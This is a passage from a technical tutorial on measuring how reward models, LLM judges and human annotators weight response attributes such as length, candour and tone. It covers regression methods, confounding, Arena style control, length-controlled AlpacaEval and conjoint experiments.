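The third step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' choices from the features, usually controlling for the difference in word count. Without this control, features that are proxies for length show up among the preferences.

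Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted annotators' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. One dataset also included annotators' written explanations, which the method did not use. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

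The descriptions match their features only loosely. The average correlation between the two was 0.33, and with 300 pairs a correlation of around 0.2 is enough to pass the test. About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values. The list of features is also incomplete. In one dataset, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct, well-described ones from 24 to 72, though it didn't improve prediction on average. The method is badly suited to correctness because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right, so a researcher who needs accuracy on the list has to add it separately.

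The first two steps don't use anyone's choices, so they can show what a set of responses can measure before anyone pays for annotation. If the two responses in every pair are equally candid, no analysis of the choices can estimate a weight for candour. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment came from a single model, prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and differed more in content. The same check is worth running on the audit set, the fixed collection of responses used to measure a reward model's weights.

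These features describe annotators' choices. To study a reward model, researchers can regress the difference between its scores for two responses on the same features. Researchers can also prompt a language model for the attributes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts written principles from preference data and tests them with AI annotators. Movva and colleagues report that their own method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

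It is also possible to look for features inside the reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training sparse autoencoders on a reward model with 7 billion parameters to find the features most responsible for raising and lowering its score. Zhang and colleagues build the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is exactly

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

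where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $w_i$ is its weight. This is an exception to the rule that nobody can look up an attribute's weight inside the network. It needs no attribute ratings, but it does require training a new reward model, so it can't reveal the weights of one already in use. The names are again a weak point. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as covering calculations, programming and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which is too broad for anyone to know what the model is rewarding.

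### Perception and prioritization

If two LLM judges disagree about the rice replies, they may differ on which reply is more candid, or they may agree on that but give candour different weights. Cao and colleagues call the first stage, comparing the replies on an attribute, perception, and the second, weighting the attribute, prioritization. They tried to separate the two using 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources, 21 LLM judges and 87 attributes. The judges ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and all were prompted language models rather than scalar reward models.

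Each judge chose a winner for every pair and, in separate calls, labelled the attributes as described above. The researchers then compared judges two at a time, leaving out the two small models with severe position bias. Judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute labels, and those that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 labelled plan B as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer labelled plan A as more insightful.

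The average hides large differences between attributes. The table uses all 21 judges. Its last column gives the share of pairs on which both judges had a consistent label when their winners differed.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Warmth | 90.8% | 86.0% | 13.5% |
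| Respectfulness | 89.3% | 72.2% | 10.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Judges that choose different winners agree about which response is longer but often disagree about which is correct, and correctness is one of the attributes with the largest weights. Agreement averaged 87.1% for the quarter of attributes that influenced verdicts least and 76.8% for the quarter that influenced them most.

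The 85.9% agreement also depends on discarding inconsistent labels. When two judges chose different winners, both had a consistent label for only 22% of the attribute comparisons. When each judge's label came from a single reading, without a swap, agreement in these cases fell to 69.5%. On matched pairs, single-reading agreement was 76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for winners, so attributes no longer showed higher agreement. The finding that judges perceive responses alike therefore holds for differences clear enough that the labels stay the same after a swap, and even then it is weak for correctness.

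To estimate prioritization, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each judge, predicting its winners from its own attribute labels:

$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if response A has more of attribute $k$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no consistent label. The intercept $b$ accounts for any general leaning towards A.

The weights were fitted separately on two halves of the data to test whether they were stable. For each judge, the two sets of weights had a correlation between 0.911 and 0.986, after the standard correction for using only half the data. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. A simulation in which every judge had the same true weights gave about 0.94, so estimation noise can't account for the difference.

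The judges' weights might still differ only because their labels do. To test this, the researchers gave every judge the same labels, decided by majority, and fitted the weights again. The average correlation was 0.575, about as low as before, and the regressions predicted 82.0% of verdicts correctly, compared with 82.2% before. In these fits, Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B put more on empathy than on correctness.

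This is good evidence that judges prioritize differently, but perception also matters. Replacing a judge's labels with another judge's reduced prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing its weights reduced it to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the relative importance of the two stages, because the replacements differ in size. They also say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. The regression would produce 87 weights even if a judge didn't combine attributes as a weighted sum.

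The fit with shared labels carries over most directly to scalar reward models. A scalar reward model can't say which response is more specific, so its labels have to come from elsewhere. Encouragingly, the shared labels predicted the judges' verdicts about as well as the judges' own labels did.

### Reweighting the labels

If a judge labels attributes well but weighs them poorly, new weights should improve its verdicts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute labels and fitted 87 new weights for each dataset to predict its reference labels. Depending on the dataset, the reference labels record people's choices, AI models' choices or a benchmark's answers. They fitted the weights on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

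Much of the gain comes from RM-Bench. In all the pairs taken from it, the preferred response is plain and the rejected one is elaborate and formatted, so length and formatting are nearly enough to identify the preferred response. Reweighting raised agreement on these pairs by 29 points. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

Reweighting made some results worse. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, agreement for the largest judge, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The attribute labels presumably lost some of the information the judge had used to pick the right answer, and 463 training pairs are few for fitting 87 weights. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges compared, but fine-tuning on the full training data did better on three of them. Fine-tuning can change how a judge represents responses as well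 as how it weighs them.

### Units and logarithms

Attributes come in different units, so their raw weights aren't comparable. Movva and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that its weight gives the change in log-odds for a typical difference between responses. These weights are convenient for ranking attributes within a dataset, but comparing them between datasets can mislead because the typical difference changes.

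Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score for each extra word. If the standard deviation of the length differences is 150 words, the standardized weight of length is 0.30. In a dataset where the standard deviation is 50 words, the same reward model has a standardized weight of 0.10. For exchange rates, it is better to convert the weights back to natural units, such as words. If candour adds 0.4 to the score, it offsets a length difference of 200 words in both datasets.

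Length often needs a logarithm as well. Fifty extra words transform a ten-word reply and are barely noticeable in a thousand-word one, so the effect of length may depend on proportions:

$$r = c + w_{\text{length}} \log_2(\text{words}) + w_{\text{candour}} \cdot \text{candour}$$

The length weight is now the amount that doubling a reply's length adds to its score. If a doubling adds 0.25 and candour adds 0.5, a reply that loses its candour must become four times as long to keep its score. A 50-word reply would have to grow to 200 words, and a 400-word reply to 1,600. The exchange rate in words now depends on the starting length, so a report has to include that length. Plotting scores against length for otherwise similar replies will show whether the raw count or the logarithm fits better. Counts that can be zero, such as the number of headings, need one added before the logarithm is taken.

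### Overlapping attributes

The list of 87 attributes includes verbosity, elaboration, detail level, depth, breadth and completeness, and a response with more of one usually has more of the others. Depth had the smallest average weight of all 87. Judges' preferences may depend little on depth, or the regression may have attributed depth's effect to its near-synonyms. Researchers can avoid some of this problem, which the next section covers, by merging near-synonyms before fitting the regression.

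A short list of attributes may work almost as well as a long one. Cao and colleagues repeated the reweighting for four judges, using only the six most heavily weighted attributes for each judge and dataset. Agreement was 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than with all 87. But the six varied across judges and datasets, so the researchers needed the long list to find them.

### Value labels that track something else

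A label named after a value may actually measure tone. For example, a third rice reply might read, "I'm so sorry, I know it's a waste, but please throw it out. Reheating won't destroy the toxin." This reply is as candid as the blunt one and much warmer. If a labelling model rates the blunt reply as more candid, it is responding to bluntness, and the weight on "candour" will partly be a penalty for warmth. The researcher should test each value label on pairs of replies that differ only in tone, where the label should show no difference, and on pairs that differ in the value but share a tone.

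A labeller's overall opinion of a response can also influence the labels it gives. In the table above, agreement on respectfulness falls from 89.3% to 72.2% when two judges prefer different responses, while agreement on verbosity hardly changes. The judges may have preferred different responses because they disagreed about which one was respectful, or each may have tended to see more respect in the response it preferred. Because the figures fit both explanations, there is reason to take value labels from a model other than the judge under study.

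An attribute's weight can mislead even when its labels are accurate. In the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasizing sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, with length held constant. They read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The weight therefore seems to reflect irrelevance rather than indifference to the environment, especially as 75% of the annotators identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. Adding an attribute for relevance to the prompt, or labelling sustainability only where the prompt makes it pertinent, would help to separate annotators' views on sustainability from their dislike of irrelevant content.

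### Preferences that no list captures

Some of what people like in a text may be hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from fields including mathematics, journalism and fiction. The judgements were real decisions, such as conferences accepting papers or readers voting for jokes. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three models. The first used only criteria that a program can check, the second added criteria that a language model can score from a written description, and the third also learned directly from the text.

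The difference between the second and third models is the articulability gap, the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that the named criteria miss. Named criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

A gap could simply mean that the researchers hadn't thought of enough criteria. They therefore estimated the value of the undiscovered ones with a method ecologists use to count unseen species. If the latest round of searching improved prediction by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the criteria still to be found should add at most about

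$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

plus an allowance for rare but valuable ones. If the last round added 0.4 points and a quarter of its proposals were new, about 0.13 points remain. The estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. A researcher compiling attributes for a reward model can use the same rule to decide when to stop looking.

Spangher and colleagues say they tested and ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they are careful not to claim that it is tacit knowledge, the kind people have but can't state. Their texts are quite unlike chatbot replies, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary preference data.

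A scalar reward model's scores contain no noise, which makes the variation that the attributes don't explain easier to interpret. If length, warmth and candour explain 60% of the variation in scores within prompts, the other 40% comes from missing attributes, errors in the labels or effects that don't simply add up. The researcher can sort the responses by how far the regression's predictions are from their scores and read those with the largest errors. If these responses have a feature in common, the researcher should add it to the list of attributes, and otherwise report the unexplained share of the variation alongside the weights.

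## Estimating weights from existing comparisons

Once responses have attribute labels, a researcher can often estimate weights without writing new text or recruiting anyone. Preference datasets already contain people's choices, and a reward model can quickly score existing responses. The researcher estimates the weights with a regression, and the main weakness of these estimates is confounding.

### Regressing on differences within a prompt

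For a scalar reward model, the outcome is the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, and the predictors are the differences in their attributes:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \sum_k w_k\,\big(a_k(x,A) - a_k(x,B)\big) + e$$

Here $e$ is whatever the attributes don't explain, and ordinary least squares finds the weights that minimise the sum of its squares. If there are several responses per prompt, regressing the scores themselves, with an intercept for each prompt, is simpler. For people's choices or an LLM judge's verdicts, a logistic regression predicts which response wins from the same attribute differences. Cao and colleagues used this method to estimate 87 weights per judge.

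The score regression needs no general intercept, because swapping A and B reverses the sign of every difference. A regression on choices should include one if A is the response that appeared first, since the intercept then measures any preference for that position. Many datasets instead store the chosen response first, so A wins every comparison and the estimated intercept grows towards infinity. The researcher then has to shuffle the sides or drop the intercept.

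A logistic coefficient is a change in log-odds, so its effect on the probability of winning depends on the starting probability. A weight of 0.4 raises a 50% chance of winning to 60%, but a 90% chance only to 93%. Near 50%, dividing the weight by four gives the approximate change in probability. For a whole dataset, one can average $w\,p(1-p)$ over all pairs, where $p$ is the predicted probability for each pair.

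Pairs are rarely independent, and the standard errors need to account for this. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, but four scores contain only three independent differences. Treating the six as separate observations makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.4, even if the unexplained parts of the four scores are unrelated. People's choices also depend on the person. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) used 137,000 pairs from the Community Alignment dataset, but only about 770 people supplied them, and each choice of one response out of four produced three pairs. The usual remedy is to cluster the errors, which allows them to be correlated within a group and treats only the groups as independent. The groups should be people when the outcome is a human choice and prompts when it is a reward model's score.

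Repeated prompts cause the same problem. In July 2025, LMArena, which runs a large public voting site, began limiting the number of votes it keeps on its most frequent prompts (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The filter removes around 10% of all votes.

Controls should include anything that affects the preference and tends to occur with the attribute under study. Accuracy and relevance to the prompt are candidates. If several chatbots wrote the responses, the identity of the chatbot is another, because chatbots differ in style and quality. A rating of overall quality is a bad control because it is almost a second measurement of the preference, so including it would absorb much of the effect the researcher wants to estimate.

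### An attribute that gets another's credit

Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 to the score of an accurate answer and gives length no weight. A researcher has 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is 100 words longer than the other.

| Number of pairs | Which answer is accurate | Lead of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Only the longer one | 1.0 |
| 20 | Both or neither | 0 |
| 20 | Only the shorter one | −1.0 |

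The longer answer scores 0.4 higher on average. A regression on length alone therefore gives each word a weight of 0.004, although adding words to an answer would not change its score. Including accuracy as a second predictor gives the correct weights of 1.0 for accuracy and zero for length.

In general, if a regression leaves out accuracy, the apparent weight of length is

$$w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{accuracy}}\,\delta$$

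where $\delta$ is the average gain in accuracy that comes with each extra word. Here $\delta$ is 0.004. In a dataset where only the shorter answer is accurate in 60 pairs and only the longer one in 20, $\delta$ is −0.004, and the same reward model appears to dislike length.

Adding accuracy to the regression helps only as far as the accuracy labels are good. If the labeller misses half of the accuracy differences at random and records them as zero, the regression gives accuracy a weight of 0.89 and still gives 100 extra words a weight of 0.22, more than half of the original false effect. A small length weight that remains after controlling for accuracy is therefore weak evidence of length bias, particularly because LLM judges often label accuracy inconsistently.

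Omitted attributes can also hide a real effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that an LLM judge classified as endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. If a reward model favours both endorsement and length, a regression on such responses that omits endorsement will underestimate the weight of length.

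Including both attributes removes this bias but makes the estimates less precise. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the researcher needs about five times as many pairs to reach the same precision.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known regression of this kind uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website, now called Arena, where users type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one strength parameter per chatbot. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from the research group behind the site, added terms for style:

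$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

The $\beta$ terms are the chatbots' strengths, and the $\gamma$ terms are weights on four style attributes: the reply's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each $z_k$ is a normalized version of

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $f$ is the length or count. Like the logarithm of length, this ratio depends on proportions, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520. The ratio works less well for counts that are often zero. A reply with one header and a reply with twenty both get the maximum value of 1 against a reply with none, so the header weight may mostly reflect whether there are any headers at all.

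LMSYS fitted the model three times, with these results:

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival should win about 56% of votes when everything else is equal. The same advantage in lists gives less than 51%. The list weight is also a real example of the effect of omitting an attribute. It is 0.111 when the regression leaves out length, and it drops by almost three quarters when length is included. Most of the apparent preference for lists is associated with the length of the replies that contain them.

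Several chatbots changed places once the ranking took style into account. Tied chatbots share a rank.

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Grok-2 mini fell from fifth to 13th. These changes in rank reflect the voters' weights only indirectly, because they also depend on how unusual a chatbot's style is and how close together its rivals' scores are. For example, controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient.

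The chatbot terms make the style weights more credible than those from a plain regression of votes on length. Each $\beta$ absorbs a chatbot's average quality, so the length weight comes largely from replies that are longer or shorter than usual for the chatbot that wrote them. The weight can still be wrong if a chatbot's longer replies are also its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The copy of *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* now on Arena's site still describes the analysis as observational and says that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang hope to run randomized trials.

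These weights describe the people who vote on the site, and a reward model trained on their votes might have quite different weights. This now matters in practice. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that since July 30, 2026, the site has also ranked chatbots with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Running the same regression on those models' scores would show how much of the voters' preference for length the models have learned.

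### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the reply to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation as one of five types, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject. The first two columns of figures are coefficients, with and without terms for length and formatting in the regression, and the last is a simple win rate.

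| Tone | With length and formatting | Without them | Win rate against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54.0% |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36.1% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 58.6% |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 63.7% |

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and the emoji coefficient was close to zero, at −0.004. Every reply has exactly one of the five tones, so the tone coefficients are informative only when compared with one another. The difference between very positive and neutral shrinks by roughly a third or more when the regression includes length and formatting, so part of the apparent reward for enthusiasm is a reward for the greater length and heavier formatting of enthusiastic replies. Tone looks even more important in the win rates, but those don't adjust for which chatbot wrote the reply.

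Chen and colleagues suggest that very negative replies do well because some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me". The coefficient therefore averages over very different kinds of prompt.

With the new terms, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turns some ordinary chats into contests between two chatbots partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the reply on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. On May 12, 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry regression. The changelog's entries from May to September 2026 mention no change to style control and don't state whether the default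 ranking applies it. Anyone who cites an Arena rank should check whether it includes style control, which moved Grok-2 mini by twelve places.

Researchers can also test attributes they choose themselves. LMSYS released votes with the style counts, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ranking code is open source.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

An earlier regression, from 2024, corrected an LLM judge. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's score is its average probability of winning. This score was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses. When they asked it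 for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in strength between chatbot $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of length, where $\ell$ is a response's length and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so a response that is already much longer than its rival gains little from further words. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and it is the same for all chatbots. The $\psi$ terms account for chatbots that do better or worse than their average on difficult instructions.

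The length-controlled win rate is the fitted model's prediction for two responses of equal length, where the length term is zero. Suppose a chatbot has a strength term of −0.6 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.61$, so the chatbot wins about half of its comparisons. At equal length, its predicted win rate is 35%.

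With the correction, the baseline model's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. An older version of GPT-4 still had a wide range, from 21.6% to 33.8%. Either the correction was incomplete or the concise answers had lost something useful, and the regression doesn't show which. The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, although the evidence for a difference was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, and its voters like longer replies too, so the correlation may have risen because the judge rewarded length more than people did.

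Because $\phi_m$ is different for every chatbot, the method doesn't yield a single length weight for the judge. Dubois and colleagues estimated the length weights to make chatbot scores fairer. They tested only simple English instructions and used only one benchmark's judging prompt.

LMSYS cites the method as a precedent for style control but normalizes length differently. Lamparth and colleagues credit the method with evaluating responses that a policy produces, which fixed benchmarks for reward models don't do, but object that it doesn't report whether other attributes changed too. For example, a policy could write shorter responses and become more overconfident, and a length-controlled win rate would not show the increase in overconfidence.

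### Why controlling for length can remove quality

In the example of the 100 pairs, a researcher without accuracy labels might decide to correct for length. The regression gives 100 extra words a weight of 0.4, so the correction subtracts 0.4 from the longer answer's reward in every pair. The shorter answer now wins when both are equally accurate, and when only the longer answer is accurate, its lead falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The original reward model had no length bias, but the corrected one is biased against length and rewards accuracy less in most of the pairs where the answers differ in accuracy.

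Dubois and colleagues exploited this error. They cut GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated responses lost because they had almost no content, but the regression attributed their losses to shortness and predicted that the chatbot would do well at equal length. The correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients, which encourages the regression to attribute poor results to a weak chatbot instead of to length, reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

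Even with perfect labels, controlling for length changes what a weight means. Suppose a safety warning adds 0.5 to a response's score, each word adds 0.005, and a warning takes 40 words. Adding a warning then raises the score by 0.7. A regression that includes length gives the warning a weight of 0.5, which is the gain when the warning replaces 40 other words. A developer needs the 0.7 to know how much reward a policy gets for adding warnings, and the 0.5 to know whether the reward model values warnings beyond their length.

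Length is a mediator if it lies on the path from an attribute to the outcome, as it does here, and a confounder if something else makes it occur with the attribute. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between the chatbot and the verdict, while LMSYS calls it a confounder. The regression is much the same either way, but if length is a mediator, controlling for it may remove some quality that required a longer response. Running the regression with and without length shows how much the estimates depend on controlling for it.

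### Linear reliance and the audit set

Lamparth and colleagues give a general definition for reward models. The linear reliance of a reward model on a list of attributes is the set of coefficients in the best linear approximation of its score on a given audit set:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the column of attribute values for a response, $r$ is its score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the audit set. The first factor adjusts for attributes that occur together, and it exists only if no attribute is an exact linear combination of the others. The second factor measures how strongly each attribute is associated with high scores. The result equals the coefficients from a least-squares regression of scores on attributes without an intercept.

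Lamparth and colleagues emphasise that $g$ depends on the reward model, the attribute list and the audit set together. Every audit set would give the same coefficients if the score were exactly a weighted sum of the listed attributes, but real scores are nonlinear, include interactions between attributes, and depend on unlisted attributes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.25 for each doubling of length. In an audit set that pairs 50-word answers with 100-word ones, the estimated weight is 0.005 per word. In a set that pairs 400-word answers with 800-word ones, the estimate is one eighth as large. The sign can also change, as the accuracy example showed.

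A policy in training soon writes responses with a different mix of length, tone and accuracy from those in an audit set collected from last year's chatbots. A researcher who plans to use the weights to predict or adjust training should therefore include the policy's own responses in the audit set. Subtracting a measured reliance from the score raises further problems, which are covered under corrections.

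The definition as written also mixes prompts, so each prompt's arbitrary constant can change $g$. Lamparth and colleagues supply a second version that these constants don't affect. One of their tests suggests how much mixing prompts matters. They applied a published length correction to five reward models and scored responses to AlpacaEval's prompts. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four state-of-the-art reward models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. The within-prompt correlations are the relevant ones because policies and best-of-N sampling choose among responses to the same prompt.

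### What predicts a reward model's errors

Verhoeven and colleagues (July 2026) used regression to study how reward models behave on pairs they have and haven't seen in training. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the PRISM dataset and another 25 on subsets of Community Alignment, all starting from a small language model with 1 billion parameters. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other 5 trained on the same dataset. They could then compare how confidently the models ranked the chosen response first when they had seen the pair and when they hadn't.

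They described each response with 84 features, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and sycophancy, and added information from the datasets, such as which chatbot wrote it. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance on a pair from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The network explained 52% of the variation in performance on held-out pairs for PRISM and 38% for Community Alignment. The researchers used SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from the features. The table gives the average size of these contributions for PRISM.

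| Group of features | Pair in the training data | Pair held out |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| How strongly the user preferred the chosen response | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Length and complexity matter more than twice as much on held-out pairs as on pairs the reward models were trained on. On held-out pairs, the models did well when the person had chosen the longer or more complex response, and badly when the person had chosen the simpler one. After training on a pair, they could often rank it correctly despite the lengths of the responses. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models learn "longer is better" as a general rule and memorize the exceptions. Compliance followed a similar pattern, where the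 exceptions were pairs in which the person had chosen a refusal.

The large contribution from chatbot identity supports including it as a control. The reward models strongly favoured some of PRISM's 21 chatbots, in roughly the same order as people did. If a regression on PRISM omits chatbot identity, the weight on length could reflect other things that the popular chatbots do well. Community Alignment avoids this problem because a single language model wrote all its responses, but the reward models did much worse on its unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

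The SHAP figures concern whether the reward model agrees with a person, so they are not weights in the sense of a change in score per unit of an attribute. A rare feature also gets a small average even if it has a strong effect when it occurs, which may partly explain why sycophancy looks so unimportant. The reward models were also weak, with accuracies of 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment, partly because the researchers deliberately trained them for longer than was best for accuracy. A repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same pattern.

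Verhoeven and colleagues warn that their results are associations and don't establish causes. Overlapping features are one reason for caution. When they reused Movva and colleagues' method for discovering features, many of the features were near duplicates of each other, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing the original list. The study's own list also has overlapping measures of length, since it counts tokens, sentences and distinct words separately. The researchers added up the contributions within a group, so they didn't have to decide how much each feature contributed, but this can't separate length from an unlisted quality, such as completeness, that longer responses also tend to have.

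## Running a conjoint experiment on a reward model

In a conjoint experiment, the researcher creates the responses and chooses their attributes, so that warm replies are long exactly as often as cool ones. A regression on existing responses can only use the variation already in them. If nearly all the warm replies are also long, its estimate of the effect of warmth will be poor.

The theory behind conjoint analysis dates from 1964, when Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out the conditions under which a person's preferences between things with several attributes amount to a sum of one value per attribute. 1000minds' *A comprehensive guide to conjoint analysis* describes how Paul Green, Vithala Rao and others turned this into a practical market research tool in the 1970s. They had people rate or rank complete product descriptions, then used regression to find the value of each attribute level,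 known as its part-worth. Later researchers mostly had people choose between products, which is closer to how people buy things, according to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026). The older method suits a scalar reward model because the model rates one response at a time.

Researchers have also run conjoint experiments on LLMs. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of immigration applicants 10,000 times, and two 2026 studies, described below, had LLMs choose hotels and hotel rooms. But as of October 2026, there appears to be no published conjoint experiment in which a scalar reward model scores responses. The procedure below adapts the method to scalar reward models, using an invented example.

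### Attributes, levels and impossible combinations

Suppose a researcher wants to study length (L), warmth (W) and candour about uncertainty (C), each with two levels coded 0 and 1. One of the prompts asks how long a sprained ankle will take to heal. A short reply has about 60 words and a long one about 160. A warm reply expresses sympathy, and a cool one doesn't. A candid reply admits that recovery times vary and that nobody can promise a date, while an uncandid one gives a single figure as if it were certain. Averaged over prompts, and unknown to the researcher, the reward model's score is

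$$r = 1.0 + 0.6L + 0.3W + 0.9C$$

The levels should cover the range that matters in practice. With only two lengths, a researcher can't tell whether the score keeps rising beyond 160 words, so anyone interested in longer replies needs a third level. Surveys of people typically have four to eight attributes, according to 1000minds, and respondents given complicated descriptions tend to take mental shortcuts. Fatigue isn't a concern with a reward model, so the practical limit is the number of responses someone has to write.

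Some combinations of attributes may be impossible. For example, a reply that refuses the request gives no instructions, so it can't have accurate or inaccurate ones. Survey researchers have the same problem with hypothetical profiles such as a doctor without a college degree (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*). Leaving out such combinations can make the attributes dependent on each other (*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, 2022).

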